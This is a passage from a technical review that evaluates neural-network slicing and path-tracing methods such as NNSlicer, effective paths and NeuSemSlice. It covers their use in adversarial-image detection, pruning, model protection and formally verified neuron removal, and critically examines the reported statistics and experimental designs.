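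On this fairly easy test, the detectors had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88 to 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. An earlier method that looked for inconsistent features scored 0.85. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) reports better detection with another kind of path. In its example, a network classified altered photographs of dogs as trucks, but their paths differed from those of both normal dog photographs and normal truck photographs.

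### Effective paths

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, did without the gates and traced backwards from the answer. Their method starts at the output neuron for the predicted category and finds the smallest set $K$ of inputs that supplies at least a share θ of its activation:

$$\sum_{k \in K} w_k x_k \ge \theta\, y$$

In practice it takes the inputs with the largest products $w_k x_k$ until the sum is large enough, then does the same for each neuron it chose. The result is the effective path. A higher θ gives a larger path, the opposite of its effect in NNSlicer. Qiu and colleagues set θ to 0.5. Tracing one image through AlexNet, an older image classifier, took 1.4 seconds, compared with 106 seconds for training the gates.

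Each synapse is either on the path or off it, so paths are easy to merge. The path for a category $c$ is the union of the paths of all training images that the network correctly put in $c$. A new image's similarity to its predicted category is then

$$J = \frac{|\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{S}_c|}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of synapses on the image's path and $\mathcal{S}_c$ the set on the category's path. On LeNet, reading handwritten digits, nearly all normal test images scored close to 1 and most adversarial ones scored lower.

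For larger networks, Qiu and colleagues calculated the similarity layer by layer and traced a second path from the runner-up category. An adversarial image's runner-up is often the correct answer, so its second path looks more normal than an ordinary image's. Their simplest detector is a weighted sum that counts low similarity to the top category and high similarity to the runner-up as signs of an adversarial image.

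This detector could handle the untargeted attacks that Wang and colleagues had left out. Its AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet and mostly between 0.85 and 0.89 on two ImageNet classifiers, with a low of 0.82 for an attack that repeatedly modifies every pixel. Against most attacks, it also did better than a detector based on critical data routing paths.

Zhang and colleagues object that effective paths omit negative contributions and include neurons whose outputs are large for every input. Both objections follow from the rule for choosing synapses. The neuron in the earlier example has three synapses, which contribute 1.8, 0.004 and −1.2 to an output of 0.604. With θ at 0.5, the chosen synapses need to contribute only 0.302, so the first is enough. The third can't enter the path at any θ, despite its large effect, because it would only lower the sum.

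Conversely, a neuron that outputs 7 for every photograph may appear in every path if its weight is large, even though it doesn't help distinguish cats from trucks. But Zhang and colleagues concede that these faults matter less for detecting adversarial inputs than for other uses.

### NNSlicer's experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran the detection experiment on ResNet10 with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each image, they sliced the network for its predicted category and recorded every synapse's contribution count. They then trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the image's category from those counts. The detector flags an image whenever the tree's prediction differs from the network's.

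The tree learned from 10,000 normal images and no adversarial ones. This is an advantage over the detectors of Wang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues, which needed examples of attacks for training, because nobody can collect examples of an attack that doesn't exist yet.

The test covered 17 attacks, including some that changed a single pixel and others that blurred or distorted the whole image. For each attack, Zhang and colleagues altered 500 normal images and gave the detector the versions that fooled the network, together with normal images. For comparison, they trained the same kind of tree on effective paths and on raw feature maps, which are the activations of the convolutional layers. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of adversarial images that raised an alarm. The last column is calculated from these two rather than taken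 from the paper, and it assumes each test had equal numbers of normal and adversarial images.

| Input to the decision tree | Average precision | Average recall | Normal images that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSlicer's slices | 0.83 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Effective paths | 0.67 | 1.00 | 49% |
| Raw feature maps | 0.63 | 0.62 | 36% |

NNSlicer's precision was between 0.82 and 0.85 for 15 of the attacks, 0.77 for the spatial distortion, and 0.65 for the single-pixel attack.

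The comparison suggests that NNSlicer's counts are more useful to a decision tree than effective paths are. It doesn't show that NNSlicer makes a better detector than the one Qiu and colleagues designed, since that detector uses similarity scores and the runner-up category.

The perfect recall is harder to interpret. A tree that picked at random among ten categories would match the network's wrong answer about a tenth of the time, and the detector would miss those images. A recall of 1.00 against every attack means the tree's output almost never matched the network's on an adversarial image, even by chance. The tree trained on effective paths had the same perfect recall despite many more false alarms, so the experimental setup, rather than the slices, may explain the result.

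Each slice starts from the network's answer, so in the last layer only the synapses leading to that answer can have non-zero counts. A tree given those counts could match the network's answer on every image, adversarial or not. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they prevented this, but they may have left out the last layer.

### How many alarms would be correct

An average precision of 0.83 sounds usable, but precision depends on how common adversarial images are. The description suggests that each adversarial image came with its normal version, which would make the test set balanced. With precision $p$ and recall $r$, the share of normal images that raise an alarm is then

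$$f = \frac{r(1-p)}{p} = \frac{1.00 \times 0.17}{0.83} \approx 0.20$$

Suppose one in 1,000 images is adversarial in actual use, which is a high rate for most systems. Among 100,000 images, the detector would catch all 100 adversarial ones but also raise about 20,500 false alarms, so only about 0.5% of its alarms would be correct.

The results for individual attacks suggest that the test sets may not have been balanced. The detector has no information about which attack is used, so its false-alarm rate should be similar in every test. But if the sets were balanced, the rate would be 18% for many of the attacks and 54% for the single-pixel attack. A simpler explanation is that every test included all 500 normal images but only the successful adversarial ones, and that changing a single pixel rarely succeeded. The false-alarm rate would then be at most about 18% in every test. The same assumption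 brings the rates for feature maps close together, at around 30%, though it doesn't explain the erratic results for effective paths. Either way, well under 1% of the alarms would be correct.

The false alarms come from the decision tree's mistakes on normal images, so a better classifier might reduce them. Zhang and colleagues chose the tree because it was easy to build and debug. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

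In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, which makes the results easier to compare. At that rate, if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even for a detector that caught every adversarial image. On a ResNet classifying CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues' detector caught between 8% and 80% of adversarial images, depending on the attack.

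The effective path detector caught fewer than 0.1% of "fooling images", meaningless patterns that the network confidently assigns to a category. Zhao and colleagues explain that an effective path starts from the predicted category, so a confident wrong answer can produce a path much like a normal one. NNSlicer also starts from the network's answer and could have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues didn't test it, and compared their own detector only with path methods whose code was public.

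The new detector caught 85% to 100% of the adversarial images on that network. For each category, it combines 21 paths, each with one neuron per layer, and checks whether the activations along them look normal. The search for each path starts with random neurons, replaces them one at a time and keeps each replacement that improves detection.

Detection succeeded partly because the search used adversarial images from all five attacks in the test. When Zhao and colleagues used examples of only one attack, detection of the two hardest attacks fell from 85% to 31%. But paths found using unrelated photographs instead of adversarial images worked nearly as well against most attacks.

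### Why an unusual slice may not contain the cause

An adversarial image changes the network's answer, so it must also change some activations. Any sufficiently detailed record of those activations could therefore reveal the attack. A slice that differs from normal slices is useful for debugging only if it contains whatever made the answer wrong.

NNSlicer could detect an adversarial image even if its slice left out the neuron most responsible for the error. In the small network whose signs cancelled, NNSlicer dropped the input with the largest effect. If an attack worked mainly through a neuron dropped in this way, the remaining counts might still look abnormal, and the detector would then correctly flag the image. A programmer who searched the slice for the cause wouldn't find that neuron.

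Experiments with other path-based detectors suggest that detection is a weak test of whether a path is right. Qiu and colleagues found that on AlexNet, their detector needed only the last three layers of the path to reach nearly its full accuracy against almost every attack. The earlier layers of the path could have been wrong without making much difference, so the detection results provide little support for them. Tracing fewer layers is much faster, though. On ResNet-50, tracing just enough layers took 0.8 seconds instead of 68.

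Zhao and colleagues have even more direct evidence that detection depends little on which neurons are identified as important by the tracing method. They drew neurons at random from effective paths and from the paths of another method, which ranks neurons by a relevance score, and used each selection in the same detector. Across five networks and five attacks, detection rates ranged from 17% to 100%, but for any given network and attack, the two selections' rates never differed by more than about five percentage points. Choosing neurons for their usefulness in detection worked better, even though those neurons didn't have to contribute to the network's answer.

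NNSlicer's result may also have an explanation that has little to do with tracing. Its detector compares the answers of two classifiers, and an attack designed to fool one may not fool the other. A second network that classified the original pixels and agreed with the first about 80% of the time might catch many adversarial images at a similar false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues didn't include this comparison. Their test with feature maps shows that not every record of the network's activations works equally well with a decision tree, but it doesn't show how well an independent classifier would do.

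The slices of normal and adversarial decisions do differ, even for attacks the tree had never seen, which would be surprising if the contribution counts were mostly noise. But the experiment supports only the claim that slices carry information about whether a decision is normal. To find out whether slices contain the cause of a wrong answer, researchers would have to change the suspicious neurons and see whether that corrects the answer.

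### Attackers who know about the detector

The 17 attacks that Zhang and colleagues used, and those that Zhao and colleagues used, were all designed to fool the classifier without regard to the detector. High recall against such attacks is therefore an optimistic estimate of security.

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) found that a detector built on effective paths could still detect attacks by people who knew how it worked, but less accurately. This is somewhat better than usual. *GGT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes reviews in which most published defences and detectors lost much of their accuracy against such attackers.

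Gan and colleagues also reduced the time needed to run such a detector on every input. In software, tracing the paths added about 15 times the normal running time on AlexNet and 51 times on ResNet50. They cut the extra time to as little as 2% by using simpler paths and redesigning the hardware. NNSlicer would probably be harder to speed up this much because it compares every activation with an average and adds up positive and negative counts.

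Most of the evidence on path-based detection comes from image classifiers that are small by current standards. The largest one Zhao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had 44 layers, and they list speech and language among the areas still to explore. Some newer work uses path tracing to intervene in a model instead of flagging inputs. *TraceRouter++* (2026) traces how harmful content spreads through language models, image generators, and models that handle both text and images, and uses the results to defend them. On three image generators, it raised the rate of successful defence by 8.5 to 23.1 percentage points. To find the relevant paths, it combines how often a feature is active, how strongly it is active, and what happens when it is set to zero. This combination worked better than any of the three measures alone.

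## Does the network still work with only the slice, or without it?

Deleting parts of a network tests a slice more directly than detecting adversarial images does, because it can show whether the slice is sufficient or necessary for the network's answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested each property in an experiment on CIFAR-10, though they presented both as practical applications. One made a network smaller by deleting everything outside the slice. The other tried to protect a network from theft by hiding the slice.

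### Keeping only the slice

Engineers prune networks by deleting synapses or neurons to make them smaller and faster. Most pruning methods are designed to preserve the network's ability to recognise every category. But an application that only has to tell dog breeds apart doesn't need the parts used only to recognise trucks, and a slice for the dog categories might show which parts it can do without.

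Zhang and colleagues chose a set of target categories, sliced the network for images from those categories, and deleted the synapses with the smallest absolute counts in each layer. They also removed any neuron that had lost all its synapses. They repeated this for many such sets and averaged the results. With 55% of the weights deleted and no retraining, the network still classified about 80% of the target images correctly.

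This is a harder test than the one NNSlicer applies with its threshold θ, because errors can build up across the whole network. The result therefore supports the claim that a slice can make predictions without retraining, at least for slices of this size. But a slice with 45% of the weights is much too large for anyone to search for a fault.

It is also unclear how much the tracing helps. When Zhang and colleagues sliced for all ten categories instead of the target ones, accuracy held up only while they deleted less than 45% of the weights. Deleting the smallest weights, without using activations, worked up to about the same point. So the contribution counts seem to add little beyond weight size unless the slicing criterion targets particular categories. Two other methods, one based on effective paths and the other on deleting neurons with small average weights, did badly throughout. A comparison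 with a simple score, such as average activation, calculated on the same target images would have been more useful.

The way accuracy is measured may also have helped the targeted slices. Suppose the targets are cats, dogs and horses, and pruning has ruined the network's ability to answer "ship" or "truck". The network then has fewer wrong answers to choose from when shown a cat. If cats were the only target, a network that always answered "cat" would score 100%. This can't explain the whole result, since always giving the same answer would score only 25% on four equally common categories. Ignoring the non-target outputs of every pruned network would make the comparison fairer, but Zhang and colleagues don't report whether they did this.

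The targeted slices were much less accurate on the categories outside the target, while pruning by weight size affected both groups about equally. The researchers see this as a trade-off, in which NNSlicer preserves the target categories at the expense of the others. The lower accuracy outside the target is probably the experiment's best evidence that the counts depend on the criterion in the right way, because a slice that worked equally well for every category would be a smaller network but not specific to any target.

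For heavier pruning, Zhang and colleagues retrained the pruned networks on 10,000 images for one epoch, a single pass through the data. On the two sets of target categories they report, NNSlicer's networks were noticeably more accurate than the others. This is useful for making small networks, but it is weaker evidence about the slice because retraining changes the weights. The result shows that the slice is a good starting point for training, but doesn't show that it worked before retraining.

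### Hiding the slice

A company that installs its network on customers' devices may want to stop them from copying it. Encryption can keep the weights secret while the network runs, but it is slow. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that took about 300 seconds to run a network for handwritten digits. They proposed protecting only the synapses with the largest absolute counts for the most valuable categories. An attacker would get the other weights and have to recover the hidden ones by retraining.

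In the experiment, half of the parameters were hidden and the attacker could retrain for five epochs with up to 50,000 images. Accuracy on the protected categories stayed below 10% when NNSlicer chose which half to hide. It was above 30% for every other method, including random choice, and reached 90% when effective paths determined what to hide. Accuracy on the unprotected categories remained high, so here too the slice was specific to its criterion.

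This result is suspiciously good, though it looks like very strong evidence that the slice is necessary, since even retraining couldn't replace it. The retrained network did worse on the protected categories than guessing among ten categories, which would classify 10% of the images correctly. And 50,000 images is the entire CIFAR-10 training set, according to *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (Lyu, Pang and Wang, 2024). An attacker with that much labelled data could discard the stolen weights and train a new network, which would normally get well past 10% after even a few epochs.

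The failure therefore comes from the retraining procedure as well as the missing slice. The exposed half may have favoured the unprotected categories too strongly for five epochs to correct, or the procedure may have changed too little of the network. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. Under the same procedure, though, losing NNSlicer's half did far more damage to the chosen categories than losing a random half.

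Ziqi Zhang, the first author of the NNSlicer paper, later led a much more sceptical study of partial protection, *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). It tested five ways of keeping part of a network inside secure hardware and running the rest outside, but didn't test NNSlicer. The protected part was the last layers, the first layers, some randomly chosen layers, the largest weights, or the non-linear operations. The attackers could start from publicly available networks, and the number of queries they needed was less than 1% of the number of training images.

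Partial protection did little to hinder attackers. Their stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies of a fully protected network, compared with 4.24 times with no protection. Attackers therefore kept roughly 85% to 90% of the advantage they would have had with every weight. The right amount to hide also varied between networks and datasets, so the owner would have to work it out each time.

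According to *No Privacy Left Outside*, all five methods divide a network after training it, by which time the private information may have spread through all the weights. This could be a problem for any method that slices a trained network, including NNSlicer, although NNSlicer's selection depends on the protected categories and might do better than choosing by size. The paper proposes dividing the network before training. The owner takes a public network as the exposed part, attaches small private parts, and trains only those on the private data. This gave the same security as protecting the whole network, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier methods. The owner knows where the private parts are because they added them, an advantage that a person debugging an existing network doesn't have.

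### Choosing neurons category by category

*NeuSemSlice*, published in a journal in 2025, contains a larger set of deletion experiments. It concedes that "slicing" a network this way is essentially neuron selection. The method scores each neuron and keeps the highest-scoring ones, whereas NNSlicer follows dependences from one neuron to the next. Three of the five scores tested are the neuron's average activation, the variance of its activation, and a combination of the two. The other two, DeepLIFT and Taylor, use gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a small change in a neuron.

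They first checked whether high scores identify neurons that matter. They ranked the neurons of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, set one tenth of them to zero at a time, and measured the remaining accuracy. If the ranking is right, zeroing a lower-ranked tenth should leave higher accuracy. The table shows the results for DeepLIFT.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy when the ranking used all images | Accuracy when each category had its own ranking |
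|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 25.8% | 0.3% |
| 10–20% | 36.8% | 8.5% |
| 20–30% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| 30–40% | 65.9% | 59.1% |
| 40–50% | 63.8% | 80.8% |

Ranking neurons separately for each category worked much better than ranking them over all images, which mixes together categories that depend on different neurons. When the network lost the top tenth of neurons for a category, it recognised almost no images of that category. Accuracy was steadily higher when it lost a lower-ranked tenth instead. Each row removes the same number of neurons, so that number alone doesn't explain the damage in the top row.

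But average activation, which involves no tracing, did slightly better than DeepLIFT in the same test. Setting the tenth of neurons with the highest average activation to zero reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Zeroing neurons with large activations changes their outputs a lot, and doing it to all of them at once gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. A simple method may be enough to find neurons whose removal breaks a network, so passing this test is weak evidence for any method.

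More surprisingly, the separate rankings did worse than the single ranking when the developers instead removed the *lowest*-scoring neurons and kept the rest, even with the same network, images and score. A method can evidently identify the most important neurons correctly but get the least important ones wrong, which is a good practical reason to test both necessity and sufficiency.

The developers blame the fixed cut-off, which keeps the same proportion of neurons everywhere even though some categories and layers need more. Removing the second tenth of the ranking left 82% accuracy for one category, while removing the fourth tenth left only 33% for another.

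NeuSemSlice therefore chooses the number of neurons separately for each layer and category, by asking how well the chosen neurons preserve the layer's similarities between images. For every pair of images $x_a$ and $x_b$, it multiplies each neuron's two activations and adds up the products:

$$M[a,b] = f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)$$

It calculates one such table, $M$, from the whole layer and another, $M_\Omega$, from the chosen neurons $\Omega$. The similarity of the two tables is

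$$\text{sim} = \frac{M_\Omega \cdot M}{\lVert M_\Omega \rVert \, \lVert M \rVert}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tables are the same apart from scale. NeuSemSlice adds neurons in order of score until the similarity passes a limit, Θ, which the developers set between 0.90 and 0.99.

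Suppose a layer has three neurons whose activations are (3, 1, 0) for one image and (0, 1, 2) for another, and that the scores rank the first neuron highest and the third next. The table for the whole layer has 10 for the first image paired with itself, 5 for the second paired with itself, and 1 for the two images together. With only the first neuron, these entries are 9, 0 and 0, and the table's similarity to that of the whole layer is 0.89. Adding the third neuron changes the entries to 9, 4 and 0 and raises the similarity to 0.99. If Θ is 0.95, the selection stops there.

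The second neuron stays out of the slice because it responds equally to both images and does little to distinguish them. The rule preserves relations between images within one layer, but it may not preserve the network's answer, because the next layer might still depend on that neuron's activation.

Finally, NeuSemSlice merges the selections in each layer, keeping every neuron selected for at least one category. The merged sets from all layers form the slice of the whole network. Taking the union avoids the cancellation that can affect NNSlicer's counts.

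### How small the merged slices are

The networks remained accurate with everything outside the merged slice set to zero, but most of the slices weren't small. The table gives one of the better results for each network.

| Network | Images | Parameters removed | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with two hidden layers | Handwritten digits | 70% | About 4 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 66% | 3 |
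| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | About 10% | Under 2 |
| ResNet101 | CIFAR-10 | 11% | 1.5 |
| VGG-19 | Ten ImageNet categories | 25% | 2.5 |

On AlexNet, the method clearly beat the alternatives. With half the parameters removed, accuracy was 89%, compared with 23% for a fixed proportion of a single ranking and 12% for a fixed proportion of the separate rankings. It had a similar lead on MobileNet, a network designed for phones. On VGG-16 and ResNet101, though, the "critical" part was about 90% of the network, so it should be able to do most of what the whole network does.

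Merging is part of the reason, since ten categories that rely on different parts of the network may together use nearly all of it. The slice for a single category should be smaller and more useful to someone investigating one wrong answer, but the main sufficiency results are for merged slices.

### What the critical neurons are good for

The developers applied the merged slices to three kinds of maintenance. The first, restructuring, removes the neurons outside the slice and then runs an existing pruning method on what is left. Across six combinations of network and data and four pruning methods, this reduced the average number of pruning rounds from 8.67 to 7.50 and increased the share of parameters removed from 37% to 40%. Accuracy usually changed very little. The gains were modest, but the choice of neurons mattered, since starting from a single ranking instead reduced VGG-16's accuracy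 to about 47%.

Re-adaptation means retraining a network to correct its mistakes. The developers made 1,000 adversarial images and retrained only the parameters of the critical neurons, on average 61% of the total. This corrected nearly all the mistakes and did 0.67 percentage points better than retraining all the parameters.

The experiment doesn't show that the fault lay in the critical neurons, because the developers never tried retraining only the *non-critical* neurons for comparison, and a large network can fit 1,000 images in many ways. The correction also didn't last. When they attacked the retrained networks again with the stronger of their two attacks, the networks classified only 0% to 20% of the new adversarial images correctly. Full retraining did about as badly, at 1% to 23%. Both procedures seem to have mostly taught the networks the particular images used in retraining.

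The results for incremental development are more impressive. A network that has learned five categories usually forgets them if it then trains only on five others. In these experiments, its accuracy on the old categories fell to zero or close to it. Freezing the neurons that were critical for the old categories and training the rest on the new ones limited the average drop to 2.8 points, compared with 23 points when training included a tenth of the old images instead. Performance on the new categories was about 1.6 points lower than with unrestricted training. With three successive groups of categories, accuracy fell most on the middle group, to as low as 63% on ResNet101.

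The paper describes the network as using the frozen parameters for the old categories and the newly trained ones for the new categories. If that means switching off the other neurons whenever an old category is at issue, the network keeps its accuracy on the old categories by construction, because nothing in the frozen part has changed. The experiment would then repeat the earlier sufficiency test, though the result would still be useful to someone who knows in advance which group an image belongs to. If the other neurons stay on and the frozen ones still work, that would be stronger evidence of sufficiency than setting the surroundings to zero, because it would show that the slice can withstand interference.

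### A subnetwork can work without being the one the network used

All these experiments have the weakness that deleting part of a network changes what the remaining neurons do. Even a highly accurate subnetwork may therefore compute the right answer differently from the full network.

A small example, which isn't from any of the papers, shows how. A network receives the input 3 and passes it to two neurons, $p$ and $r$, which both output 3. The next layer and the output are

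$$s = \max(0,\, p), \qquad q = \max(0,\, r - 2p), \qquad o = s + q$$

In the full network, $q$ receives 3 − 6 = −3, so its rectifier outputs zero. The answer comes entirely from $p$ through $s$.

| Neurons kept | $p$ | $r$ | $s$ | $q$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only $p$ and $s$ | 3 | removed | 3 | removed | 3 |
| Only $r$ and $q$ | removed | 3 | removed | 3 | 3 |

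Removing $p$ allows $q$ to activate, and $q$ then contributes exactly the 3 that was lost. Each pair is therefore sufficient, and neither is necessary. The two deletion tests give the same results for both pairs, although only one pair produced the answer in the full network.

The second pair would badly mislead someone looking for a fault. Raising the $r$-to-$q$ weight from 1 to 1.5 wouldn't change the full network's output for this input.

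Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this happens in real image classifiers. They considered methods that look for a small set of neurons with nearly the same output as the full network:

$$\underset{m}{\arg\min}\; L\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{with at most } \kappa \text{ neurons kept}$$

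Here $\Phi(x)$ is the full network's output for the image $x$, $a$ lists the activations, and $m$ multiplies each of them by 1 to keep the neuron or 0 to remove it. $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The formula does not require the kept neurons to have been active.

To show this, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately removed only active neurons. It left "dead" neurons, those with an activation of zero, in place even though they had no effect on the output. At each step, it estimated how much each neuron affected the output and removed the least important active one. As active neurons were removed, some dead ones became active. The researchers ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept a tenth of the neurons. About 69% of those had been dead in the full network.

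Nobody would use that algorithm in practice, so the result for an existing method matters more. Wang and colleagues find their critical data routing paths with the same kind of search, but use adjustable gates instead of ones and zeros. About 8% of the neurons on those paths were originally dead. The figure was higher when the gates started at random values instead of 1. Wang and colleagues started theirs at 1 without discussing why, and Khakzar and colleagues think this kept the paths close to the neurons the network had used. This evidence suggests that the objection is serious for this kind of search in general but weakens Wang and colleagues' own results only to a limited extent.

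### Choosing by contribution instead

The remedy that Khakzar and colleagues propose is to score each neuron in the intact network and keep the highest-scoring ones. Their simpler score multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient of the output:

$$c_j = \left| a_j \, \frac{\partial \Phi(x)}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

This score estimates how much the output would change if the activation dropped to zero. A second score, a version of integrated gradients, averages the gradient over 50 steps between zero and the actual activation. Neither can select a dead neuron, because both multiply by $a_j$. The resulting paths therefore exclude dead neurons by definition, which doesn't show that the paths are right.

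Khakzar and colleagues offer some independent evidence. They restricted the network to a path containing 2% of its neurons and generated an image to make it respond as strongly as possible. For a photograph of figs, the paths chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs. Most paths found by pruning produced something like noise, though the path from gates that started at 1 was again an exception.

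They also used the paths to mark the important pixels in each image, deleted those pixels, and retrained a network on what was left. If the marked pixels matter, the new network should do badly. On CIFAR-10, the summary score for accuracy was 0.57 with their better method and 0.74 when they scored the pixels directly in the same way. GradCAM, an established method that traces nothing through the earlier layers, scored 0.58. So the paths lead to sensible pixels, but this doesn't show that they are the right paths, because GradCAM did about as well without them.

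The strongest form of the objection doesn't apply to NNSlicer, because it traces the run of the intact network and selects by contribution, rather than searching for any subnetwork that happens to work. In the small example it could never select $r$, because the tracing stops at a rectifier with a negative input. NeuSemSlice also takes its scores from the intact network.

Khakzar and colleagues take a zero activation to mean that a feature is missing, and conclude that a dead neuron contributes nothing. NNSlicer, however, can assign a large contribution to a neuron that is usually on but happens to be off. Both views are reasonable, because they answer different questions. If a network fails to recognise a cat because its ear detector stayed off, that inactivity is part of the explanation, and a method that excludes every dead neuron will miss it. But this argument applies only to neurons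 whose inactivity affected the output, so it doesn't justify including a neuron like $r$, which had no effect until someone removed another part of the network.

The objection still applies to the deletion *tests*, however the slice was chosen. When a pruned network gets 80% of the target images right, some of those answers may depend on neurons that became active only because of the pruning. After retraining, the original route may be gone altogether. This matters a great deal if the slice is supposed to explain the full network's answer, but not if an engineer just wants a smaller network that works. Research on circuits in language models has the same problem.

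A researcher can check this by deleting everything outside the slice and comparing the remaining neurons' activations with their activations in the full network. In the example, $p$ and $s$ both stay at 3, but $q$ rises from 0 to 3, which reveals the detour. The comparison takes only one extra run per image, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor *NeuSemSlice* reports making it.

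## What can be proved about a reduced network

Deleting parts of a network and counting the correct answers tests a slice only on the images used in the test. Weiser's slices of ordinary programs had a guarantee that covered every input, but NNSlicer's contribution counts provide no such guarantee.

For a network, a guarantee would say that the reduced network $N'$ stays close to the original $N$ throughout a stated region $D$ of possible inputs:

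$$|N'(x) - N(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

The outputs can differ by at most δ, so they are identical if δ is 0. The region can be everything the network might receive, as with a static slice, or a small neighbourhood of one input, which is closer to a dynamic slice. A single input needs no proof, because we can run both networks and compare their outputs, but a region usually contains far too many inputs to test this way.

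A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 2), where ReLU is the rectifier, always outputs 0 when x is between 0 and 1, so we can remove it for that range. We can't remove it if x ranges from 0 to 3, because it outputs 1 when x is 3. Someone who tested only 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would wrongly conclude that it always outputs 0 on this larger range.

### Four kinds of removable neuron

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, used a verifier to look for removable neurons. A verifier searches a region of inputs for one with a specified property, and either finds such an input, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. A neuron is safe to remove only if the verifier proves that no input in the region would expose its removal.

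A neuron is *phase-redundant* if the number entering its rectifier stays on one side of zero throughout the region. If that number is always negative, the neuron outputs 0 and we can remove it. If it is always positive, the neuron outputs it unchanged, and we can merge the neuron's formula into the next neuron's. For example, when x is between 2 and 3, a later neuron that computes 3 × ReLU(x − 2) + 1 can compute 3x − 5 directly. The verifier confirms that a neuron is phase-redundant by searching the region for an input that puts this number on the other side of zero and finding none.

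The output of a *forward-redundant* neuron varies, but later layers cancel the effect of replacing it. Suppose the output $y$ is between 0 and 1 and goes only to a neuron that computes ReLU(y − 5). Replacing $y$ with 0 changes the second neuron's input, but its output is 0 either way. To check for this kind of redundancy, the verifier compares two copies of the later layers, one with the replacement and one without, and searches for an input that makes their values differ a chosen number of layers later.

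For a classifier, it may be enough that removing a neuron never changes the winning category. Such a neuron is called *result-preserving redundant*. In one of Lahav and Katz's examples, replacing a neuron with 0 changes the two outputs from 1.3 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.6, so the first category still wins. The verifier searches for an input that the original and reduced networks classify differently.

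Finally, a neuron is *relaxed-redundant* if a straight line can replace its rectifier with only a small error. When the rectifier receives numbers between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$, the best line has a maximum error of

$$\frac{-l\,u}{2(u-l)}$$

For x between 0 and 3, the input to the ReLU in ReLU(x − 2) lies between −2 and 1. Replacing ReLU(x − 2) with the line (x − 1)/3 therefore changes the output by at most 1/3. This check needs only the two input bounds, not a search by the verifier.

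A neuron can be removable and still be relevant. For x between 2 and 3, ReLU(x − 2) might carry the entire signal, and it is removable only because another neuron can take over its arithmetic. Removing it can hide the source of a fault. If the neuron should have subtracted 1 instead of 2, the merged formula would still be wrong, with −5 where it should have −2, but the neuron that contained the mistake would be gone. Verified removal therefore yields a smaller network that behaves the same way, but not quite a list of the neurons responsible for an answer.

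### Splitting the input domain

Lahav and Katz tested their method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 310 neurons in total.

Over the whole input domain, they could remove only 4.2% of the neurons without changing the outputs. Allowing small errors helped little.

| Largest error allowed per neuron | Neurons removed | Guaranteed limit on the output error |
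|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

The limits grow quickly because each layer's weights can enlarge the errors from the layer before. Lahav and Katz think the true errors are much smaller than these limits, but the last row shows that a tolerance applied one neuron at a time, like NNSlicer's θ, can guarantee little about the final output.

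Splitting the domain worked far better. Lahav and Katz call this "slicing", though they slice the set of inputs rather than the network. In the small example, ReLU(x − 2) isn't removable between 0 and 3. If we split the range at 2, it is always off in the lower part and always on in the upper part, so it is removable in both, with a different replacement in each.

They divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight equal parts, which gave 8⁵ = 32,768 sub-domains, each with its own reduced network. To use the result, one looks up which sub-domain an input belongs to and runs that network. In a random sample of 50 sub-domains, they removed 82.5% of the neurons on average. (A chart of the same result gives the sample as 10.)

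That average combines two guarantees. Phase-redundant neurons made up 70.2% of the network, and removing them leaves every output unchanged. Another 12.3% were result-preserving, so removing them is guaranteed to preserve only the winning category. This second figure is less certain, because neurons that can be removed one at a time may not be removable together. A final check that the whole set could be removed succeeded in 75% of the sub-domains. The paper reports that 24.6% more neurons were removable in those, which would make the average across all sub-domains about 18%, not 12.3%.

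In some sub-domains, the method removed every neuron and left a single linear formula, while in another it removed only 58% of them.

Lahav and Katz don't report total running times, but their time limits give some idea of how long the procedure can take. They first used optimisation software to bound the range of every neuron, with a limit of 10 seconds per bound. For 300 rectifiers with two bounds each, that is at most 100 minutes per sub-domain. This step alone identified 68.5% of the neurons as phase-redundant, out of 70.2% for the full procedure. They then ran 100,000 random inputs to rule out most of the remaining candidates, which left about 15 neurons for the verifier, with a limit of four hours per query. One query for each could take up to 60 hours, which is probably why they ran the full procedure on only a sample.

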